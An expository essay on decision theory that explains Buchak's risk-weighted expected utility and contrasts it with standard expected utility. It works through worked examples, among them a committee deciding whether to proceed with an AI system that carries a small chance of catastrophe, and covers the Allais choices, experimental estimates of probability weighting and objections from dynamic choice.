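# Risk-weighted expected utility and rational risk aversion about AI catastrophe

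## Expected utility and the different meanings of risk aversion

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational person chooses when the results are uncertain. She multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a more permissive theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), on which a rational person may give bad results more weight than their probability. The difference matters for advanced AI because building it may bring a small probability of an enormous loss.

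Suppose, for illustration, that Ruth and Daniel sit on a committee deciding whether to proceed with a powerful AI system. They agree that the system has a 90% chance of leading to a very good future and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. They also agree on how good each outcome would be, scoring the good future 100, the catastrophe 0, and a future without the system 85. Ruth votes to proceed and Daniel votes to hold back, though both have read the same evidence and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. What could they be disagreeing about?

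### The standard theory

Decision theorists describe a choice with five terms. An act is something the person can do. A state is a fact outside her control that affects how the act turns out. An outcome is what results from an act in a given state. Probability measures how likely something is, usually in the sense of how confident the person is of it, though some theorists mean how confident the evidence entitles her to be. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, or how strongly she prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is then

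EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P(o given A) is the probability of that outcome if she does A, and U(o) is its utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* considers someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has utility 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, she either gets wet in the rain (utility 0) or walks dry and unburdened (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so she should take it.

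The same entry then changes the utilities to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free. The outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the recommendation reverses. The theory therefore requires the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. (The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so a score of 0 for catastrophe does not mean that catastrophe is neutral.) When Ruth and Daniel agree on how good the outcomes are, their agreement is quite demanding, because it includes the claim that the loss from a future without the system to catastrophe is more than five times the gain the system could bring.

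Utility need not measure self-interest. Many theorists take it to measure a person's preferences, which may be entirely about other people. The philosopher John Broome takes it to measure what is objectively better. For a committee deciding about AI, the natural reading of utility is how good the future would be for everyone.

The expected utility of proceeding is (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 0) = 90, and holding back is worth 85, so expected utility theory favors proceeding, as Ruth does. As Buchak points out, on this theory two people with the same utilities and probabilities must rank every gamble the same way. Daniel would have to be either irrational or wrong about how he values the outcomes. Buchak thinks there is another possibility, because a person must also decide how far to accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better, and her probabilities and utilities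 don't determine that.

People who vote like Daniel are often called "risk-averse", but the term covers at least four attitudes, and only some of them could explain his vote.

### Four attitudes under one name

The oldest explanation of risk aversion is diminishing marginal utility: each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket that gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and otherwise nothing. It makes sense, he argued, for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for it, but not for a pauper. The odds and prizes are the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the money is worth to each. Plotted on a graph, diminishing marginal utility gives a curve that rises ever more slowly, and anyone with such a curve who maximises expected utility will prefer a sure sum to a gamble that pays the same sum on average. Orthodox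 theory treats this as the whole of rational risk aversion. (When the research organisation Forethought, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), proposes training AI systems to prefer a sure $40 to a half-chance of $100, it is recommending this attitude for the AI's own preferences over resources and leaves open how much risk humans should take.)

A person can also prefer the sure sum because she gives extra weight to the worse outcome. Such a person is called risk-avoidant in REU, and she may value the hundredth dollar as much as the first. Buchak distinguishes the two attitudes with an example in which Alice and Bob both choose a guaranteed $50 over a fair coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much from the second $50 as from the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing.

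Suppose that $0, $50 and $100 have utilities of 0, 90 and 100 for Alice. The coin-flip then has an expected utility of 50, compared with 90 for the sure $50, so she needs no special attitude to risk to refuse it. Bob's utilities equal the dollar amounts, so the two options have the same expected utility for him, and under expected utility theory he would be indifferent between them. He prefers the sure $50 because he discounts the chance of doing better than the minimum. If he squares that chance, so that one half counts as one quarter, the coin-flip is worth $25 to him.

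One choice cannot reveal which of them is which, but a second can. Offer both a sure $25 or a coin-flip between $0 and $50. Half a bus fare is of little use to Alice, so she gambles. Bob takes the $25, since by his reckoning the flip is now worth only $12.50. (Alice's marginal utility diminishes above the price of the ticket, and below that price she has good reason to take chances.)

A defender of the orthodox view can describe any one of Bob's choices with a curved utility function, but this becomes harder as the choices accumulate. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which concerns someone who would refuse a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich she was. If diminishing marginal utility explains her refusal, she must also refuse a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum whatever. Hardly anyone is like that, though plenty of people refuse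 the small bet. This is decent evidence that a second attitude exists, but it doesn't show that the attitude is rational. Not everyone who accepts the criticism accepts Buchak's remedy. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley report the complaint that orthodoxy conflates two types of attitude, but they object that a free-standing risk function makes people's attitudes to risk wholly distinct from their desires.

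Diminishing marginal utility can't account for risk aversion in Ruth and Daniel's case, because the committee's scale measures utility itself, not money, computing power, or economic growth. If doubling humanity's resources would make the future less than twice as good, the scores of 85 and 100 already reflect this. Giving extra weight to the worse outcome could still account for risk aversion here.

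Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options whose probabilities are not precisely known. The standard example is Ellsberg's urn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022). The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, which would make sense if they thought black less likely than red. But most of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think black *more* likely. In both cases, they seem to prefer the bet with a known chance of winning. Real decisions about AI involve many unknown probabilities, and ambiguity aversion might well influence a real person in Daniel's position. In the example, however, Daniel accepts a probability of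 exactly 10%, so ambiguity aversion doesn't explain his choice.

The last attitude is a dislike of making no difference. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* gives an example from philanthropy. One button has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody. The second saves more lives on average (12 rather than 9.9), yet many people feel drawn to the first because pressing the second will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the second button could save only 900 people, it would save 9 lives on average, fewer than the first. Someone who cares especially about preventing the worst outcome, the deaths of 900 people, might still press it, and could call themselves risk-averse just as someone who prefers the first button could.

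The first of those two is worried about her own record, while the second is worried about the state of the world. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, observe that people often cite risk aversion when they fund poverty relief over the prevention of human extinction, even when they accept that preventing extinction has the higher expected value. They argue that this explanation works only if the risk is that one's own contribution comes to nothing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Greaves explained that this aversion counts against work on extinction because one person's effort has only a minuscule chance of changing whether humanity dies out early. Daniel votes by comparing two futures for the world, without asking how much of either would be his own doing.

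### Caution and pessimism

Suppose Daniel has the same risk function as Bob, r(p) = p², where p is the probability of doing at least as well as some outcome. His 90% chance of the good future then gets a weight of 0.9² = 0.81, and the catastrophe gets the remaining 0.19, which is more than its 10% probability. Proceeding is worth 81 to him, which is less than 85, so he votes against it.

A third committee member, Helen, also votes against, but for a different reason. She is an ordinary expected utility maximiser who thinks the probability of catastrophe is 19%.

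| | Probability of catastrophe | Weight on catastrophe | Value of proceeding | Vote (holding back = 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 0.10 | 90 | Proceed |
| Daniel | 10% | 0.19 | 81 | Hold back |
| Helen | 19% | 0.19 | 81 | Hold back |

Helen is more pessimistic than her colleagues, but she is not risk-averse in any of the four senses. Her pessimism is a belief, which can be well or badly supported and should respond to evidence. If a convincing safety test lowered her estimate to 10%, she would vote with Ruth, whereas Daniel has accepted 10% all along. Buchak insists on this distinction. She writes that the risk function describes how a person goes about realising his aims, given what he believes and wants, and does not measure how strongly he believes that things will go well or badly for him.

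The two are easy to confuse because choices alone often don't separate them. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she would bet. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, shows how this method goes wrong with the example of a man who knows that a coin is fair but will pay no more than 10 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar on heads. Ramsey's method would wrongly put his degree of belief in heads at one in ten, because the price he will pay depends on both his belief and his attitude to risk.

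Neth also shows that the two can be distinguished. Whatever a person's attitude to risk in Buchak's sense, she will want the better prize on the event that she thinks more probable. A tester could therefore offer Daniel and Helen a choice between two tickets for the same prize. One pays out if some event happens, and the other pays out if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 15 of the 100 balls are red. Someone who gives the event a probability of 10% will choose the urn ticket, while someone who gives it 19% will bet on the event. The event could not be extinction itself, because the method assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever happens, and no one could spend winnings after it. The tester would have to use an earlier event, such as a serious accident at an AI laboratory.

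Public arguments about AI rarely include such a test. Someone who says that the danger is too great to go ahead may think that disaster is likely. She may think it unlikely and still be unwilling to take the risk, or she may be an expected utility maximiser who thinks that even a small probability of so large a loss outweighs the gains. These positions need different replies. New evidence about how AI systems behave bears directly on the first, but someone who holds the second could accept all of it without changing her mind. Rethink Priorities likewise reports that colleagues there sometimes agree on the probabilities and values of outcomes but disagree about how to weigh low probabilities and negative outcomes.

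Mixing up the two can also lead people to count caution twice. Suppose an adviser believes the risk is 10% but reports 19% to be on the safe side. If Daniel treats 19% as the adviser's actual estimate and applies his risk function to it, the good future gets a weight of 0.81², or about 0.66, and the catastrophe gets about 0.34. The value of proceeding then falls to about 66, which reflects more caution than either of them intended.

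### Kinds of catastrophe, and who builds AI

So far we have represented catastrophe by a single utility. But AI catastrophe can mean at least three things, and someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes needs to know which of them is worst.

Human extinction is the death of every human being, which rules out any recovery. The term covers extinction caused by an AI system's own actions and extinction caused by people with AI's help, for instance with a weapon they could not have made without it.

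Permanent loss of human control means that people survive but AI systems make the decisions that shape the future, and humans cannot take that power back. How bad this would be depends on how the systems use their power, and life under them might be comfortable or wretched.

Lasting tyranny is rule by a person or small group who use advanced AI to hold power that nobody else can take from them. The AI may work exactly as its operators intend. Humans remain in control, but almost none of them share in it.

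Who builds the technology may affect how likely each of these is. Development is concentrated when one body or a few, such as companies or governments, build and control advanced AI, and diffuse when many independent bodies do. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between the two, and where they fall doesn't depend only on the number of developers. Ten companies that all answer to one government are closer to concentrated development than ten independent companies are. A single company can also build a model and then spread control of it widely by publishing it for anyone to run and modify.

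## Risk-weighted expected utility: the formula and the risk function

Daniel's calculation was easy because the committee considered only two outcomes. He squared his 90% chance of the good future and gave the remaining weight to the catastrophe. If the outcomes also included tyranny or loss of control, he would need a rule for dividing the weight among them. Buchak's rule starts from expected utility written in a different form.

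### Expected utility as a series of gains

Buchak gives the example of a trip to the beach. The trip has a utility of 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected utility is (0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 6) = 4.

We can also reach the same number in steps. The trip is worth at least 2 in any weather. Weather that is at least warm has a 0.8 chance and adds 1, and hot weather has a 0.4 chance and adds another 3. This gives 2 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) = 4. The two methods always agree because the second only splits each utility into steps. For example, the 6 for a hot day is 2 + 1 + 3.

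The second method makes it easier to see what a person might want to change. Buchak (2017) explains in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* that expected utility theory sets the weight of each possible gain equal to the probability of getting it. But someone who cares more about how things go in the worse states may give a gain a weight of less than 0.8 when she has a 0.8 chance of getting it. The risk function r gives the weight she uses.

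To state this in general, list the outcomes of an act A from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. Then

EU(A) = U(x₁) + P₂ × [U(x₂) − U(x₁)] + … + Pₙ × [U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁)]

REU(A) = U(x₁) + r(P₂) × [U(x₂) − U(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁)]

The only difference is that r is applied to each probability. Since r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, an impossible gain gets no weight and a certain gain gets full weight. r must not fall as the probability rises. Neth follows Buchak in also requiring r to be strictly increasing and continuous, so that a more probable gain always gets more weight and a tiny change in probability never changes the weight suddenly.

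If r(p) = p², the 0.8 chance of at least a warm day gets a weight of 0.64 and the 0.4 chance of a hot one gets 0.16. The trip is then worth 2 + (0.64 × 1) + (0.16 × 3) = 3.12. If staying at home had a utility of 3.5, an expected utility maximiser would go to the beach, but a person with this risk function would stay at home.

An outcome's weight is r of the chance of doing at least that well, minus r of the chance of doing better. Cold weather therefore gets a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, warm weather gets 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48, and hot weather gets 0.16. Warm and hot weather are equally probable, but warm weather gets three times the weight because it ranks lower. The weights still add up to 1.

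### The birdwatcher

For a gamble with two possible outcomes, r matters only at a single point. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from each new species however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve, Shapwick Heath, she is sure to see 49 new species. At another, Leighton Moss, she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely.

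Leighton Moss has an expected utility of 50 and Shapwick Heath has 49, so according to expected utility theory she should go to Leighton Moss. The risk-weighted expected utility of Leighton Moss is 0 + r(½) × 100. Shapwick Heath's is 49 whatever her risk function is, because its outcome is certain. So if she maximizes risk-weighted expected utility, she should choose Shapwick Heath when 100 × r(½) is less than 49, that is, when r(½) is below 0.49.

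This requires only a slight departure from expected utility. If r(p) = pᵏ, any k above about 1.03 is enough. Pettigrew regards k = 1.5 as moderate risk aversion. The table gives the number of species seen for certain that Sheila would value as much as various chances of seeing 100 species (and otherwise none).

| Chance of 100 species | r(p) = p | r(p) = p^1.5 | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | about 72 | 64 |
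| 50% | 50 | about 35 | 25 |
| 10% | 10 | about 3 | 1 |

The function p² that we use for Daniel is therefore fairly cautious. Sheila would give up an even chance of 100 species for a guarantee of 26.

### The Allais choices

An expected utility theorist could still explain a real birdwatcher's choice by saying that her hundredth species may please her less than her first. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that this kind of diminishing utility cannot explain.

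The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, each paying nothing otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people choose the certain $1 million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

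Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak's book on the theory, lays the options out by event. We can do the same with a lottery of 100 tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

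The two choices differ only in what tickets 1–89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option. The usual preferences therefore violate the sure-thing principle, the rule that a preference between two options should not depend on states in which both give the same outcome.

They also rule out any utility function under expected utility theory. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring the sure million means that

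u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million means that

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other, so no values of u₀, u₁ and u₅ satisfy both, however steeply marginal utility diminishes.

REU allows both preferences at once. Suppose the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². The sure million is worth 1. The gamble has a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, slightly less than the sure million. In the second choice, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, while the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121.

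The reason lies in ticket 100, where aiming for the $5 million means giving up the $1 million in both choices. In the first choice, this lowers the chance of getting at least $1 million from 1 to 0.99, which reduces risk-weighted expected utility by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. In the second, it lowers the chance from 0.11 to 0.10, which reduces it by 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. The reduction is more than nine times as large when the lost percentage point removes a certainty. Aiming for the $5 million also adds 0.01 in both choices, which is less than the first reduction but well above the second.

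But a convex risk function doesn't guarantee these preferences. With r(p) = p², and utilities of 0 for nothing and 1 for $1 million, they arise only if the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99. If its utility were 5, the first gamble would score 1.0201, and even someone with this risk function would take it. Buchak's theory therefore explains the usual answers using both a utility function with some diminishing marginal utility for money and a risk function that gives extra weight to the worse outcome.

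### Convex, concave and linear risk functions

The shape of r determines a person's attitude to risk. If r is convex, its graph curves upward, like that of p², and a gain gets proportionally less weight the less likely it is, so the person is risk-avoidant. If r is concave, like the square root of p, unlikely gains get proportionally more weight, and the person is risk-inclined. If r is linear, then r(p) = p and the formula reduces to expected utility, so expected utility theory is a special case of Buchak's theory.

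Buchak illustrates the three types with a man choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). It therefore guarantees him a utility of 1, with an 80% chance of gaining another 3, a 30% chance of another 2 on top of that and a 1% chance of another 1.

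| Risk function | Start-up | Stable job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p² | 3.10 | 4 | Stable job |
| r(p) = p | 4.01 | 4 | Start-up, just |
| r(p) = √p | 4.88 | 4 | Start-up |

Raising k in r(p) = pᵏ makes a person more cautious. The weight of every uncertain gain shrinks towards zero, and the value of an option approaches the utility of its worst outcome. With k = 10, the beach trip is worth about 2.11, barely more than a cold day. At the limit, the person ignores probabilities and follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Maximin needs a risk function that is 0 for every probability below 1 and jumps to 1 at certainty, which breaks the requirement that r increase without jumps.

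The scale we choose for utility doesn't affect how REU ranks options. If we multiply every utility by a positive number a and then add b, every gap between outcomes is multiplied by a, while b cancels out of the gaps and remains only in the first term. Every option's REU becomes a × REU + b, which preserves the ranking. For example, multiplying the beach utilities by 10 and subtracting 50 turns them into −30, −20 and 10. The trip's REU is then −30 + (0.64 × 10) + (0.16 × 30) = −18.8, which equals 10 × 3.12 − 50. The same formula therefore works for negative utilities.

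### Unlikely disasters and unlikely triumphs

For decisions about catastrophe, the two ends of the risk function matter most. Suppose the worst outcome has a small probability q. The chance of doing better is 1 − q, so the worst outcome gets a weight of 1 − r(1 − q), roughly q times the slope of r near 1. If instead the best outcome has probability q, its weight is r(q), roughly q times the slope of r near 0.

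The slope of p² is 2p, which is 2 at one end and 0 at the other. An unlikely disaster therefore gets about twice its probability, and an unlikely triumph gets almost nothing:

| Probability | Weight as the worst outcome | Weight as the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.001999 | 0.000001 |

The two effects differ greatly in size. The disaster's weight is never more than double its probability, but the triumph's weight, as a fraction of its probability, falls towards zero as the triumph becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.1%, the triumph's weight is a thousandth of its probability, and at one in a million it is a millionth. Someone with this risk function worries somewhat more than an expected utility maximiser about small chances of disaster, and is nearly indifferent to small chances of triumph.

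An outcome gets the extra weight because of its rank, so an unlikely outcome in the middle of the range may not get any. With r(p) = p², an unlikely outcome's weight roughly equals its probability if the person has about an even chance of doing better, because the slope of p² at one half is 1.

Someone with a power function needs k = 10 to give unlikely disasters ten times their probability, and this makes her extremely cautious about everything. An even chance of 100 species would be worth about a tenth of a species to her. But other functions are steep near 1 without being extreme elsewhere. One example, constructed here for illustration, is r(p) = 0.9p + 0.1p¹⁰⁰. It is convex and close to a straight line for most of its length, so an even chance of 100 species is worth 45. Its slope at 1 is 10.9, so a one-in-a-thousand disaster gets a weight slightly more than ten times its probability.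 Its slope at 0 is 0.9, so an equally unlikely triumph gets a weight of nine-tenths its probability. We therefore can't infer how someone would weigh a small chance of extinction from how she feels about coin flips.

### From Quiggin to Buchak

Economists had been replacing probabilities with other weights long before Buchak. Quiggin (2022), in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, recalls that Handa published such a model in 1977, and that it could favor one option over another that was better in every state of the world. The problem comes from transforming the probability of each outcome separately. If we square the three beach probabilities one by one, the trip is worth (0.04 × 2) + (0.16 × 3) + (0.16 × 6) = 1.52. A person using this rule would therefore swap the trip for a guaranteed utility of 1.9, even though the trip's worst outcome, a cold day, has a utility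 of 2.

The *Journal of Political Economy* received many comments pointing out the error, including one from Quiggin. Two years later, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a similar weighting in prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose and measures gains and losses from a reference point. They avoided the problem by assuming that people first discard any option that is plainly worse than another.

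Quiggin's solution was to make an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. In his example, a person's annual wage is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, between $20,000.01 and $21,000, but the person also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. Winning the job is about as probable as earning any specific wage in the range, but Quiggin thought it reasonable to give the extreme outcome a different weight.

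He called the theory "anticipated utility", and economists now call it rank-dependent utility. His 1982 axioms implied that a chance of one half must have a weight of one half. That restriction would have required Sheila to go to Leighton Moss, but later versions of the theory dropped it. Others discovered the same formula independently, including Allais and the economist Menahem Yaari, both in 1987. Tversky and Kahneman rebuilt prospect theory around the formula in 1992.

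Most of the mathematics was therefore in place when Buchak published *Risk and Rationality* in 2013. Her theory extends Quiggin's to cases where the probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief. More importantly, while Kahneman and Tversky wanted to describe how people choose, Buchak claims that people who choose by her formula can be rational, which many decision theorists deny.

In the book, Buchak also proves a representation theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, she can be described as maximising REU, with exactly one probability function, exactly one risk function, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. Similar theorems for expected utility have stricter conditions, because they include a version of the sure-thing principle. Buchak replaces it with weaker conditions. One determines the person's probabilities, and another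 keeps the principle only for comparisons between gambles that rank the states in the same order from worst to best.

Because the three functions are unique, a person's preferences as a whole determine how much of her caution comes from diminishing marginal utility and how much from her attitude to risk. The theorem also makes the dispute with orthodoxy more precise, though it doesn't settle it, since the two sides can argue about which conditions a rational person must satisfy.

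Briggs points out that the theorem shares some limitations with the best-known theorem for expected utility, by the statistician Leonard Savage. Both theorems assume, for example, that a person has preferences over an implausibly large range of acts, and can't represent acts that change the probabilities of the states. So Daniel's committee would have to define its states with care, perhaps as facts about whether the system *would* cause a catastrophe if the committee went ahead.

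### What experiments find

The theorem shows that anyone who meets the conditions has a risk function, but it doesn't show how to find it. Neth's procedure starts with an event for which the person is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, which means that she gives it a probability of one half. The next step is to find the sure outcome that she values exactly as much as a bet on that event. If losing the bet has utility 0 and winning has utility 1, the utility of the sure outcome is r(½). For the man who would pay only 10 cents for an even chance of a dollar, r(½) is 0.1, assuming each cent is worth the same to him.

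Economists have collected a lot of evidence of roughly this kind, mostly to test prospect theory. For gambles that involve only gains, that theory's "probability weighting function" plays the same role as r. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries.

The average curve rises steeply near 0, flattens in the middle and steepens again near 1, so it is not convex. Economists call this shape an inverse S. (Buchak and some others call it S-shaped, but Imai and colleagues use that name for the opposite and much rarer pattern.) Two numbers summarise the curve. The first, which averages 0.68, measures how strongly people respond to changes in probability, where 1 is a full response. The second, which averages 0.98, measures the curve's overall height, where 1 means neither optimism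 nor pessimism.

We can estimate roughly what this implies by putting both averages into a formula the economists commonly fit, w(p) = 0.98p^0.68 ÷ (0.98p^0.68 + (1 − p)^0.68). A 10% chance of the worst outcome then gets a weight of about 0.19, the same as Daniel gives it. But a 10% chance of the *best* outcome gets about 0.18, whereas Daniel gives it 0.01. So the average person in these studies, unlike Daniel, also overweights unlikely good outcomes, as a buyer of lottery tickets does.

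An even chance gets a weight of about 0.495, which is too high for Sheila to choose Shapwick Heath. People in the experiments do refuse fair coin-flips for money, but on these averages nearly all of that reluctance comes from diminishing marginal utility. This counts against using p² to describe ordinary caution. Only 1.2% of the estimates used a simple power function, but that figure reflects which formulas researchers chose to fit, not how well power functions perform.

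In *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (2025), another version of the same work, Imai and colleagues call the variation between the studies behind these averages "vast". They predict that almost any future study will find the weak response to changes in probability, but they can't say confidently whether it will find optimism or pessimism. How an experimenter asks the question is among the best predictors of the answer. People asked to choose from a list of sure sums respond less to probability than people given a list in which the probabilities vary.

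If r were a settled attitude, the results shouldn't depend this much on how people are asked, and some economists suspect that the experiments are measuring something else. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers a model in which the inverse S appears because people find it hard to compare a gamble with a sure sum. The model predicts that the pattern can reverse if people instead name the probability that would make the gamble as good as the sum, and other researchers have found inconsistencies of this kind. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) attributes the curve to perception. In the model that best fits people's choices, the mind represents probabilities near 0 and 1 more precisely than those in the middle, and the same pattern appears in perceptual tasks.

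Imai and colleagues cite two other experiments that support this suspicion. In one, the economist Ryan Oprea removed the risk from the task but kept it equally complicated, and people's answers showed the same weak response. In the other, Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider let people see samples of the outcomes of gambles whose odds they already knew, and the weak response disappeared. Buchak's risk function is meant to capture how much a person cares about the worse possibilities once she understands the odds. If these economists are right, much of the inverse S comes from trouble understanding the odds, and the experiments are weaker evidence about people's risk functions than the number of estimates suggests.

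## Whether it is rational to give worse outcomes extra weight

Even if experimenters could measure people's risk functions exactly, they would only learn how people choose, and people often choose badly. Buchak goes further and claims that Daniel's vote against the AI system can be as rational as Ruth's vote for it.

### What utilities and probabilities leave open

Buchak's claim concerns means-end rationality, which means choosing well given one's aims and beliefs, whatever those aims are. Most acts could lead to several outcomes, only one of which will happen. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* quotes Buchak's argument that a person therefore needs a strategy for realising her aims as a whole. She can prioritise guaranteeing something fairly good or keeping the chance of something very good. Her utilities and probabilities don't determine which of these she should prioritise.

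Expected utility theorists hold that a person should weight each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results, which already assumes a particular attitude to risk, given by the risk function r(p) = p. Buchak argues that nobody can reason from their aims to a choice without taking some attitude to risk, even if it is the one that expected utility theory recommends. Averaging would be an obvious choice if the committee were going to receive the average of the possible futures, but it will get only one of them.

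Buchak has to show that no requirement of rationality rules out Daniel's preferences, and her critics have proposed several that would. She doesn't have to show that Ruth is wrong, since expected utility is a special case of REU.

### The sure-thing principle

Someone who makes the usual Allais choices violates the sure-thing principle because she lets tickets 1–89 affect her decision, although in each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. In both choices, her options on the other eleven tickets are $1 million on every ticket, or $5 million on ten and nothing on ticket 100.

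The principle's defenders think such tickets can't give her a reason for her choice. If one of the first 89 tickets wins, her choice makes no difference. So she should choose as if one of the other eleven will win, and she faces the same eleven tickets both times.

Buchak rejects the last step. When tickets 1–89 pay $1 million, only ticket 100 keeps the person from having a guaranteed prize, but when they pay nothing, she will probably win nothing whichever option she chooses. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015), a reply to two critics, Buchak holds that an outcome and a whole act each have a fixed value, but part of an act has no fixed value as a means apart from the act it belongs to. She says that insisting it must have one assumes the conclusion.

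Buchak can reject the sure-thing principle and still keep several weaker ones. Briggs notes that REU never favors an act over another that does better in every state, and that none of the weaker principles Buchak accepts entails the sure-thing principle. This will hardly persuade anyone who finds the sure-thing principle self-evident, but her opponents have no deeper premise that she must accept. Critics have therefore looked for cases in which violating the principle leaves people worse off by their own standards.

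### Turning down free information

Suppose the committee can run a free safety test before it votes. The system has an even chance of passing. A pass would raise the probability of the good future from 90% to 93%, and a fail would lower it to 87%.

After a pass, Daniel would value proceeding at 0.93² × 100 = 86.5, more than the 85 he gets from holding back, so he would vote to proceed. After a fail, he would value proceeding at 75.7 and hold back. Before the test, he can foresee that this plan gives him a 46.5% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 85 and a 3.5% chance of catastrophe. Its REU is (0.965² × 85) + (0.465² × 15) = 82.4.

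| Daniel's plan | Possible outcomes | REU |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the test and hold back | 85 | 85 |
| Run the test, then vote as he prefers | 100, 85 or 0 | 82.4 |
| Run the test and hold back whatever it shows | 85 | 85 |

If Daniel expects to vote according to the preferences he will have after seeing the result, he would rather not see it, and would give up as much as 2.6 points to prevent the test. Ruth has no reason to prevent it, since the expected utility of proceeding is 93 after a pass and 87 after a fail, and she would proceed either way. Someone who maximises expected utility never has reason to give up anything to avoid free information, unless learning it has some other effect.

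Daniel's trouble comes from violating the sure-thing principle. The first two plans have the same result if the system fails, but he prefers the first plan before he knows whether the system has passed and the second once he knows that it has.

The problem gets worse if running the test also brings a benefit of 1 point. The second plan is then worth 83.4, so Daniel still skips the test and gets 85. But he could have run the test, held back whatever the result, and got 86 for certain. Briggs used the Allais choices to make an objection of this form.

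Buchak's answer depends on how a person should choose over time. A naive chooser picks whatever looks best now and ignores what he will want later. Naive Daniel might run the test intending to hold back, then proceed after a pass. Buchak agrees that this is irrational, and a bookmaker could make money from him by charging him each time he changed his mind. A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and treats them as fixed, like the Daniel who skips the test. A resolute chooser makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, so resolute Daniel runs the test, collects the extra point and holds back.

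Buchak defends the sophisticated chooser by saying that the plan worth 86 was never available to him, because he could not choose all of it at any single time. Briggs replies that the plan was available because the chooser could perform each step. Buchak answers that sophisticated choice only makes sense if Daniel today and Daniel tomorrow are related like two different people. Two people can each do the best they can, given what the other will do, and end up with something worse for both without either being irrational. If Daniel is instead a single agent who lasts through time, he should choose resolutely, and then he loses nothing.

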